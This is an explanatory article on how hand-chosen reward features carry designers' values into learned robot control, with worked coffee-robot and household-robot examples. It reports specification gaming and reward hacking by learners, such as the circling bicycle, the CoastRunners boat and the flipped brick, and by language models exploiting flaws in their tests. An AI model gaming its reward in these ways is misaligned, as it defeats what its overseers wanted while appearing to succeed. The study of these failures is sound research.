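# How hand-chosen features carry designers' values into learned robot control

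## What are features, and where do a designer's values enter?

In robot learning, a feature is a number that software computes from a robot's situation, such as the distance between its gripper and the nearest person. Engineers combine features into a reward, the score that the robot's learning algorithm is designed to increase. In the classic methods, a designer picks the features by hand before learning starts. If the robot then learns by trial and error, the designer also decides how much each feature counts. If it learns from people, by watching them or sensing when they push it off course, it works out the weights from what they do. In both cases, anything that no feature measures has no weight of its own. The list of features is therefore one of the places where judgements about what matters enter a robot, often without anyone thinking of them as judgements at the time.

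### The coffee robot

Researchers often illustrate the problem with the example of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated a version in which the robot at first optimizes only path length (labelled "velocity"). It heads straight for its goal, over the laptop, but the simulated person would prefer it to carry the coffee around the laptop. The researchers also gave the task to ten volunteers, who had to push a real seven-joint arm away from the laptop as it moved.

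The state is the full condition of the arm and its surroundings at one moment, including the angle and speed of every joint, the position of the cup, how full it is, and whether the laptop's files are backed up. No robot can measure all of this. Observations are the measurements that reach the learning system, typically joint angles, depth-camera images and estimated object positions, and the observation space is the set of possible measurements. An action is a command to the motors, here a torque at each joint. A policy is the rule that picks an action for each situation, and a trajectory is one complete course of behaviour. The reward function gives a number at each step, and the total over a trajectory is the return. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which matters little for a reach across a table. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one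 state to the next and the reward together make up a Markov decision process.

Like the robot, the person watching the arm has only partial observations, and attends to some parts of the scene while ignoring others. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that it is unreasonable to expect the person's summary of the scene to match the robot's without deliberate work.

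### A reward as a weighted sum

Much of the research on learning rewards from people uses a linear reward:

R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, and Φ(τ) is a list of totals, one for each feature. The software computes every feature φ at each state in the trajectory and adds up the results. θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means to multiply each total by its weight and sum the products. More of a feature raises the return if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The robot looks for the trajectory with the highest return.

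In an example with invented figures, the arm can carry the coffee along two routes. The straight route has a length of 1.0 and a total of 0.8 for closeness to the laptop. The detour has a length of 1.3 and a closeness total of 0.1. With a weight of −1 on both features, the straight route scores −1.8 and the detour −1.4, so the arm takes the detour. If the weight on length stays at −1 but the weight on closeness is nearer to zero than about −0.43, the straight route scores higher and the arm carries the coffee over the laptop.

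To learn weights from a person, the robot also needs an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to the reward they have in mind. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they aim for high reward and sometimes miss:

P(τ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(τ))

P(τ) is the probability that the person produces trajectory τ, and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum over all possible trajectories makes the probabilities add up to one. Under the weights of −1 above, a person is exp(0.4), or about 1.5, times as likely to take the detour as the straight route. Some versions multiply the return by a number, β, that represents how closely people are expected to follow the reward. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains that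 β is zero for someone who acts at random and infinite for someone who never errs.

### Fitting weights to a fixed list

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then gave algorithms for finding a reward. The reward can be a table with an entry for every state when the problem is small, but for very large or infinite problems they approximated it as a linear combination of features. They also noticed that many rewards explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Arora and Doshi treat this difficulty as central to the field in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

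Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked around that ambiguity by seeking a policy that performs as well as the expert instead of trying to recover the true reward. Their method takes as input a list of features and the expert's average total for each one. The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the pool, and repeats until the margin is negligible. This works because return is the weighted sum of the feature totals, so a policy (or a mixture of policies) whose totals match the expert's earns the same return under any weights. The guarantee covers any reward that the features can express and weakens for other rewards.

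"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method on a simulated highway with 15 features, five for the car's lane or side of the road and ten for the distance to the closest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a polite one and one that involved hitting as many cars as possible. The learner copied both of these styles using the same features, with a weight on collisions of about −0.08 for the first and +0.23 for the second.

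Many mixtures of policies can match the same feature totals. To choose among them, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrations' totals and shows no further preference. That distribution is the exponential formula above. The method learns by adjusting each weight according to the gap between the feature total in the demonstrations and the total the current model predicts, until the gaps close. They applied it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On trips held out for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

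Between 2000 and 2008, methods for finding θ improved a good deal, but researchers still supplied the features Φ themselves. Abbeel and Ng listed constructing features automatically as an open problem.

### Why the list stays short

The highway example uses 15 features, the taxi example uses 22, and the helicopter aerobatics example, which Arora and Doshi describe as an early success of IRL, uses 24. These are small numbers for such complicated behaviour, but engineers have good reasons to keep them low.

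The most important is data. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the number of demonstrations sufficient for their guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features, so going from 15 features to 30 a little more than doubles it. (Ziebart and colleagues report slower, logarithmic growth for their own bounds.) Without a feature list, a learner must work out from raw images both what is relevant and how much it counts, which Bobu, Peng and colleagues note can take thousands of demonstrations per task. The reason is that one demonstration fits many explanations. In the coffee robot's case, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a single demonstration of steering a cup round a laptop also fits a person who likes keeping cups upright or taking curved paths. A short feature list rules out most such explanations in advance.

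Speed also matters when a person is pushing the arm and expects it to respond. Losey and colleagues needed answers within milliseconds to seconds, and exact methods for inferring a person's hidden preferences were too slow. Their method estimates the trajectory the person seems to want, subtracts the feature totals of the robot's own plan from those of that trajectory, and changes the weights in proportion to the difference. With only a few features, the weight update takes little computation, though the arm must still plan a new path. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also supports using a small feature set, because a robot that learns while in use sees too little data to search a large space of rewards.

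Engineers can also inspect a short list of features. If they see a positive weight on collisions, they know that something is wrong, but they can't check the millions of parameters in an image-based policy this way. The learned weights carry over to any new setting with the same features, an advantage that *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) mentions alongside better generalisation. These advantages all depend on having the right features. Bobu, Peng and colleagues, who are sympathetic to feature sets, call the added structure "useful only if correct".

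### Four choices, and what omission does

Choosing the features for the coffee robot involves at least four decisions, some harder to undo than others.

| Choice | For the coffee robot | What a later change requires |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot senses | A camera with a view of the desk, or joint sensors alone | New hardware or a new source of data |
| Which features the software computes | Code that turns the image into a distance to the laptop | New code, or training for the new feature |
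| Which features the reward may use | Path length alone, or path length and distance to the laptop | An edit to the reward |
| How much each feature counts | So much extra length for so much extra distance | Tuning by hand, or feedback from people |

Ordinary demonstrations and corrections change only the bottom row, though newer methods let people change the feature set as well. The other rows fix the hypothesis space, the set of all rewards the robot can consider. With a linear reward, that set contains every possible weighting of the features the robot may use. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues observe that the choice of features restricts which rewards a robot can learn even when a neural network, rather than a weighted sum, combines them.

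A robot can compute a feature that its reward function cannot use. In the 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues, a person pushes a robot arm to make it carry cups closer to the table. The robot's model includes the table so that the arm can avoid collisions, but distance to the table is not one of the features its reward function can use, so the robot cannot learn the person's preference.

Leaving a feature out of the reward has the same effect on the robot's choices as including it with a weight of zero. Without the laptop feature, the straight route in the example above scores −1.0 and the detour −1.3. Two routes of equal length score the same even if one passes directly over the keyboard. If the route over the keyboard is a millimetre shorter, it scores higher, however great the danger to the laptop.

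The omission also changes how the robot interprets people. A robot that scores routes only by length considers the detour about three quarters as likely as the straight route. It therefore interprets someone who carefully steers the cup round the laptop as having meant to go straight and been a little clumsy.

A controller may protect the laptop even if its reward omits it. Another feature may happen to do so, for instance if a penalty for being near the person keeps the arm to the far side of the desk. A rule outside the reward may also forbid the arm from entering certain regions. The omission is evidence about the whole controller only after someone has checked for both.

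### What "designer values" means

"Value" here means whatever a design gives weight to, whether or not anyone intended it. (It is unrelated to the "value function" of reinforcement learning, which is an expected return.) An engineer who would never hold a full cup over a colleague's laptop can build an arm that does it every time, because the first version scored only path length and nobody revised it. The design's values depend on which differences between trajectories can change the robot's behaviour, not on the engineer's own convictions.

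The robotics literature seldom uses the word "values", but it does describe how a designer's values enter. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues write that a designer who chooses a class of reward functions implicitly assumes that what the person wants lies somewhere in that class. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, add that the designer's specification may not reflect the wishes of the people the robot will meet later. In their example, one person may want coffee as fast as possible and not mind a mess, while another would rather wait than have it spilled. If the reward includes both speed and spilling, the two people disagree about the weights, and each can teach the robot their own. If it includes only speed, the designer has already favored the first person.

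In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues assume that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance costs, among other things. Their 22 features describe roads and turns, and none measures safety or stress directly. If a driver avoids a small street because children play there, the model represents this as a dislike of small roads.

### The case for engineering convenience

One could object that choosing features is often mundane, and that a feature list is an approximation like any other in engineering. The designer starts with whatever is easy to measure and adds features when the robot performs badly. Abbeel and Ng come close to this position. They call the assumption of a reward linear in the features "fairly unrestrictive" when the feature set is rich enough, and note that one feature for every state-action pair could express any reward. They also show that if the best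 weighted sum of features doesn't match the true reward exactly, the learned policy falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest error at any state.

For many choices, the convenience view is right. An engineer can replace two features with their sum and their difference and still express every reward as before by changing the weights. Abbeel and Ng mention staying far from pedestrians as one of the things drivers care about, but their highway features leave pedestrians out. This omission harms nobody in a simulation of cars on a highway. An omission matters when the robot's possible trajectories differ in what was left out, someone cares about the difference, and nothing else in the controller accounts for it.

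The reassurance about graceful degradation fails under those same conditions. For the coffee robot, a reward that omits the laptop is accurate at almost every state but badly wrong at the few where the cup hangs over the keyboard. The bound depends on the largest error, so it is loose when the missing feature is something people care about a great deal. A "rich enough" feature set doesn't easily solve the problem either, because a short list was attractive for needing little data, and a feature for every state and action loses that advantage.

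The choice of units can also affect what a robot learns from people's corrections. One of the update rules that Losey and colleagues tested assumes that a push is meant to change a single feature, and adjusts only the feature that changed most. They first scale all their features to the same sensitivity. If they had instead measured tilt in degrees and distance to the laptop in metres, a push away from the laptop that tipped the cup slightly would have taught the robot about tilt rather than distance.

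In practice, the two views differ over testing. Someone who sees the feature list as a convenience will improve it when performance drops. This works if the performance measure can detect what is missing, which a return computed from the same features cannot do. An outside measure may also miss it if the measure suits a different use from the robot's. Ziebart and colleagues judged their taxi model by how well it predicted drivers' routes, and for prediction it hardly matters whether a driver avoids a street because of its size or because of the children on it. But they also wanted the model to recommend routes. The two explanations lead to different advice about a small road with no children or a large one beside a school, and the model can represent only the explanation about road size.

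## What goes wrong when a reward leaves out or mismeasures what people care about?

If a reward omits or mismeasures part of what people wanted, a robot that learns by trial and error can behave worse while its return keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Three well-known cases from 1998 to 2017 come from simulations and a computer game. They are still useful because a particular reward term explains each one.

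### The bicycle, the boat and the brick

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal. An untrained controller almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so they used reward shaping, which means adding extra reward to guide learning. They rewarded the bicycle for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so the extra reward didn't measure net progress. The bicycle learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest. It could keep gaining reward this way for as long as it stayed upright.

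OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and assumed that the game's score would reflect this. But players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round it. The learner found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

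Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm never learned this from a reward for the finished stack alone, so they added smaller rewards along the way. The published version gives 0.125 for getting the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a completed stack. They used height to detect a grasp because they reasoned that a brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. While designing the reward, however, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, its underside. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised the underside and earned the grasping reward whether or not the arm had a secure hold.

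The same team ran into two other problems. In one, the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it, because it would have stopped earning the grasping reward before it started earning the stacking reward. In the other, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip that was unsuitable for stacking.

A year after the bicycle experiment, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) explained several such bugs and showed how to avoid them. The designer gives each state a number called a potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for a step is the potential after the step minus the potential before it. If later rewards are discounted, the designer first multiplies the new potential by the discount factor. Without discounting, a bicycle that rides 10 metres closer to the goal gains 10 and loses 10 when it rides back, so a full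 circle earns no net shaping reward. Adding this shaping reward doesn't change which policies are optimal.

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy for the reward it is added to, even if that reward is wrong. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, but in OpenAI's own account, the target score was the whole reward. If so, potential-based shaping would have helped the boat learn sooner to circle the lagoon. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler shaping that can change the optimal policy.

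Shaping isn't always necessary. Popov and colleagues started the arm at various points along the path of a controller that could already stack bricks. From these starts, the arm learned the task within a million simulated steps, with a reward only for the finished stack. This removes the error-prone reward terms, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

More often, engineers watch what the robot learns, adjust the reward and train again. Booth and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, through computational experiments and by observing experts. They found that a reward tuned this way can overfit, working less well with learning algorithms other than the one used during tuning. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in each state, although the algorithm maximises total reward. Judged that way,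 the bicycle's shaping term looks sensible, since moving towards the goal is good. The problem appears only when someone adds up the rewards over a whole circle. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, also treat trial-and-error tuning as a warning sign.

### More capable learners, worse outcomes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied when flawed rewards do harm. They built nine such rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained learners on each flawed reward, which they called the proxy, and evaluated them with another reward that they treated as the true one.

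"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) describes three types of error in a proxy reward. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as cars' average velocity in place of commute time. In an error of scope, the proxy measures only part of the relevant area or period, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and may push congestion onto local streets. In the weighted sum, misweighting is an error in the weights θ, while ontological and scope errors are errors in the features φ.

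The table shows whether the true reward fell as Pan and colleagues trained larger neural networks on each proxy.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Velocity replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
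| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Penalty on health costs too small | Misweighting | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Ontological | Yes, without a sudden shift |

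The true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies and for four of the five with feature errors. Nine hand-built examples are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that feature errors are more serious than wrong weights.

The velocity proxy shows how a sudden fall can happen. The learner controls some of the cars joining a busy highway from a ramp. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average velocity, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room. But the average commute got longer, because the cars on the ramp stayed there. A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen the cars merge sensibly and had little warning of the change.

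Training time, precision of control and quality of information also mattered, along with network size. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, but with longer training the true reward rose for a while and then fell. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy about the same. More COVID-19 testing gave the learner better information about infections, but it also slightly lowered the true reward.

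A proxy can lead to these failures even when it correlates positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between the two over 30 trajectories for each policy they examined. It was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell, and was negative only for the velocity proxy. The correlation was also higher early in training than when the learner's proxy reward peaked. A designer who compares a proxy with the real goal on early, clumsy behaviour may therefore find good agreement that later disappears.

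They also tried to detect the failures automatically by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that a person had approved. Every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five problems.

In the insulin result, "true reward" means the expected financial cost to a patient. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall. A patient who struggles to pay might call this a failure, while one with good insurance might think the proxy was right. Whether the reward is misspecified depends on which patient it is supposed to serve, and the study's true reward reflects the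 first patient's priorities.

### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Pan and colleagues used networks that were small even in 2022, and no physical robots. Much of the later evidence comes from language models. Since late 2024, researchers have reported many cases of these models exploiting flaws in the tests that score them, and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks appears to make this more common. This doesn't happen with every model, however. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried to produce the behaviour with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, but reinforcement learning produced less of it in Qwen 3 models than they expected. When they trained models directly on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS models generalised the behaviour to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

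A learned reward can also go wrong by including a feature that merely accompanied what people wanted. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents such a reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how likely people are to find an output acceptable, s is a spurious feature that their stated preferences happened to favour, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reward that tracks what people want. In an example from the paper, the reward looks predictive in training, yet optimising it makes acceptable outputs rarer. For the coffee robot, s could be slow movement, if the people who steered carefully round the laptop also tended to move slowly. An arm trained on such a reward could get a higher reward by moving slowly over the keyboard than by going round it at a normal speed.

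### A model of omission

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) derived mathematical conditions under which omitting attributes from a reward must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and utility U rises continuously with each of them. The robot optimises a proxy that depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C rises with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute k also has a lowest possible value, b_k. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

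Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that strictly increases with each of its J attributes. If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase its score, so the state could not have been final.

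Driving an attribute to its minimum may be harmless if the minimum isn't very bad. Theorem 2 deals with cases where the minimum is very bad. It assumes that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns from each attribute, along with some technical conditions, ensure this.

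Under the compactness condition, fully optimising any proxy of the kind in Theorem 1 brings utility to or below any given level, however low, if the minimum of even one omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, the robot can fully optimise some proxy without this guaranteed loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender, but it also applies to a household robot. Suppose utility is A + B + C + D, where A is speed, B is tidiness, C is care with fragile objects and D is quiet, all in arbitrary units. None of the four can go below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer can easily measure speed and tidiness, so the proxy is A + B. The robot starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. It then raises A and B together, which forces C and D down.

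| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the table, the incomplete reward works well and takes the robot to the best possible state, with all four attributes at 5. The proxy is still rising at that point, so the robot continues. The last stage is the most wasteful, because care and quiet each fall from 1 to 0 and utility drops by almost 2 while the proxy rises only from 14 to 14.1. The final state is worse than the starting one, as the person would have seen by measuring C and D. The loss stops at 14.1 only because the attributes can't go below 0.

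### Do real robots fit the model?

The model requires every attribute to compete for the same resources. The coffee robot fits when the shortest route crosses the laptop, since more safety then means a longer path. If someone moves the laptop to the other end of the desk, the two stop competing and a reward for path length alone does no damage. One of the Riverraid proxies behaved in a similar way. It rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. (Some learners also found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, which earned a high proxy reward.)

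The model also places no limit on optimisation. A real arm may have only a few seconds to plan and a modest network, so it may never find the damaging behaviour. These limits offer some protection when the learner is weak, but Pan and colleagues found that this protection disappears as learners improve. A designer could instead deliberately stop optimising early. In the example above, the right place to stop is a proxy score of 10, but the designer couldn't tell that from the proxy alone. Someone would have to measure care and quiet, or at least notice them getting worse.

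The harm from leaving an attribute out of a reward depends on what the robot can affect. The unlimited loss in Theorem 2 applies only to attributes that can fall far enough. An arm bolted to a desk can ruin a laptop or injure someone within reach, but it can't drive every omitted attribute down indefinitely. The theorems also assume that more of each attribute in the proxy always scores higher. They don't cover a reward that stops increasing once the robot reaches a reasonable speed, which gives the robot less incentive to sacrifice everything else for speed.

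Given these limits, the theorems don't imply disaster for every robot whose reward omits a feature, but they show why good early performance is poor evidence that the omission is harmless.

### Including everything isn't enough

Neth (2026) pointed out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model considers only proxies that leave something out, so it doesn't cover the obvious remedy of including every attribute. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to proxies that increase with everything people care about but make different trade-offs between those things than people would.

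Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible attribute values are bounded, some complete proxy drives utility to a given level or below exactly when a state on the frontier has utility that low. In the household example, the worst frontier states have one attribute at 10 and the others at 0, for a utility of 10, which is lower than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out care and quiet.

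An ordinary weighted sum can come close to this. If the reward includes all four attributes, with a weight of 10 on speed and 1 on each of the others, the robot's reward is highest when speed is about 9.9 and each of the others is about 1, which gives a utility of 12.8. So a complete list of features with bad weights can do more damage than a shorter list with good ones. But feedback can still correct the weights.

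Cross and colleagues also studied rewards that agree with human values almost everywhere. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, misvaluing a single state can be enough to cause the worst outcome. Their example is a railway junction where two switches give four possible settings. The system values three settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the one in which the trains crash. For continuous worlds, they prove that however strict a test of average agreement is, a reward with a narrow spike at the worst state can pass it and still lead a powerful enough optimiser to that state.

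These proofs establish that bad rewards exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. They call the spiked reward unnatural and expect that most natural rewards passing a strict test would be well aligned. Simple rewards have an advantage here, because a narrow spike is harder to express with a short list of smooth features. Still, the flipped brick came from a similar error. The height term worked only when the brick was the right way up, and the robot learned to get the reward by turning it upside down.

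### Updating the reward as the robot works

If an incomplete reward works well at first, a person could change it before it starts doing harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version of their model in which the person checks the world at regular intervals, then keeps the reward, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing. A robot might make a tiny gain on the proxy while doing enormous harm to something else before the person can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only when doing so raises the proxy. The person should then build the proxy from the attributes that add the most utility per unit of resource used. Close to the current state, any gain on that proxy also raises utility, provided that utility has diminishing returns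 and the resources needed to raise an attribute don't fall as it rises.

In the household example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start, it is 0.5 for speed and tidiness and 0.07 for care and quiet, so the right proxy is A + B (speed and tidiness). When all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot. If the robot overshoots until speed and tidiness reach 6, care and quiet are more sensitive (0.13 against 0.08), and the person should switch the proxy to C + D (care and quiet).

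The person has to know a lot for this to work. In the model, they see all the attributes, including those with no feature, and know how much each one matters at the moment. Someone who could do that for a real robot could have written a much better reward in the first place. The person also has to revise the reward quickly enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require a limit on how fast the robot changes the world between checks, and the robot must not interfere with the updates. Gradual wear on the furniture leaves time for several revisions, but coffee spilled on a keyboard doesn't. The person can switch to C + D only if the robot has features for care and quiet.

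### Penalising side effects

Another approach is to penalise the robot for changing things it has no instructions about, so the designer doesn't need to list everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the ideal case, where the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was. If the proxy gives the attributes it includes the same value the person does, every gain on the proxy is a real gain, and the robot can't make things worse.

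The robot may not be able to make things better either. In the household example, holding care and quiet at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units. Speed and tidiness share the remaining 2, and their sum is highest when both are at 1, where they already are. The robot therefore does nothing and utility stays at 16, though giving up a little care and quiet would have raised it to 20.

A designer can't tell a robot to preserve attributes that nobody has identified, so researchers have proposed penalising changes to the world as a whole. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), for example, suggested comparing the likely future world with the world as it would have been if the system had never existed. The robot still needs a way to measure the difference. If the measure counts every moved object equally, an arm that tidies a desk gets a large penalty for doing its job, while an arm that spills coffee into a laptop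 without moving anything else gets a small one. Giving the laptop extra weight solves this but requires the designer to have thought of the laptop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect robust penalties of this kind to remain hard to build.

The two approaches also work better together. At each check, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the rest constant. In the household example, the robot first trades care for speed until both are at 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. It then likewise trades quiet for tidiness and reaches 20, the maximum. The reward never includes more than two attributes, but the person has to know about all four, and the robot has to be able to hold any two of them constant.

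## Why can later feedback fail to correct a missing feature?

People can try to correct a robot's wrong reward by choosing between trajectories, demonstrating the task or pushing the arm. The usual learning methods respond to such feedback by changing only the weights θ, so when people care about something that has no feature, the robot either learns nothing from the feedback or attributes it to a feature it does have.

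### Feedback that teaches the robot nothing

Suppose the coffee robot's reward uses two features, path length and the cup's average height above the desk. A person compares two paths with the same length and average height. One passes 0.1 m from the laptop and the other passes 0.5 m from it, and the person prefers the second.

The standard model of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, applies the exponential formula for noisily rational people to two options:

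P(far) = exp(θ·Φ(far)) / [exp(θ·Φ(far)) + exp(θ·Φ(near))]

The two paths have equal features, Φ(far) = Φ(near), so θ·Φ is the same for both whatever the weights θ are. The two exponentials are therefore equal and the fraction is 1/2, which means every set of weights predicts a 50:50 choice.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its prior probability for each θ by the probability of the person's answer given that θ, then rescales the results to add up to one. Here it multiplies every prior probability by 1/2, and the rescaling cancels this factor. After n answers the factor is (1/2)ⁿ for every θ, which also cancels, so the robot's belief does not change even if the person chooses the far path a thousand times.

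Other kinds of feedback have the same problem. A demonstration of the far path can teach the robot about length and height, but a demonstration of the near path would teach it the same things. The update rule of Losey and colleagues leaves the weights unchanged because both paths have the same feature totals. A neural network that receives only these two features would also give both paths the same output, because its inputs are the same for both.

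The robot won't discover the laptop by asking questions, either. A robot that chooses its own questions typically picks the one whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about θ, and the expected reduction from comparing these two paths is zero. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this method in *Asking Smarter Questions* for a simulated arm that carries coffee past a laptop. They point out that if a robot asks someone to compare two trajectories on features where they agree, the answer provides no information.

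A long run of identical answers should still look suspicious. Under every θ, the chance that someone picks the far path ten times out of ten is 1 in 1,024. But Bayes' rule only compares the available weights with one another, and they all gave these answers the same low probability. To detect the problem, the robot needs a separate check on whether any of its weights fit the answers.

### Feedback that the robot misreads

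Real corrections usually change at least one listed feature. Suppose that in one room the laptop sits on the desk, and each time the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, they also lift it by 0.2 m without changing the path length. The robot treats each correction as the person choosing the new path over the old one.

Two possible hypotheses about the person are a weight of +5 per metre of height ("higher is better") and a weight of −5 ("lower is better"). Under the first, the corrected path scores 5 × 0.2 = 1 more than the original, so the model gives the correction a probability of e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. Under the second, it scores 1 less, and the probability is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Each such correction therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "higher is better" by e, about 2.7. If the robot starts with even odds, three corrections raise them to about 20 to 1, and ten raise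 them to about 22,000 to 1.

The person has no opinion about height. In this room nobody would notice the mistake, because a robot that has learned to raise the cup also moves it away from the laptop, as the person wanted. But if someone moves the laptop to a high shelf, the robot will still raise the cup, now bringing it closer to the laptop, because of corrections meant to protect the laptop. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied misread corrections of this kind with a real robot arm.

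### Why more data makes the robot surer but no more accurate

Each correction in the first room multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the robot's confidence grows as fast as it would if the height explanation were true. With more data, the robot's belief settles on whichever candidate weights best predict the feedback. If the true reward is among the candidates and the data are varied enough, those weights are correct. Otherwise, they are only the ones that fit the feedback best in the situations where people gave it. A narrow spread of belief shows that the data separate the candidates well, but it is not evidence that any of them is correct.

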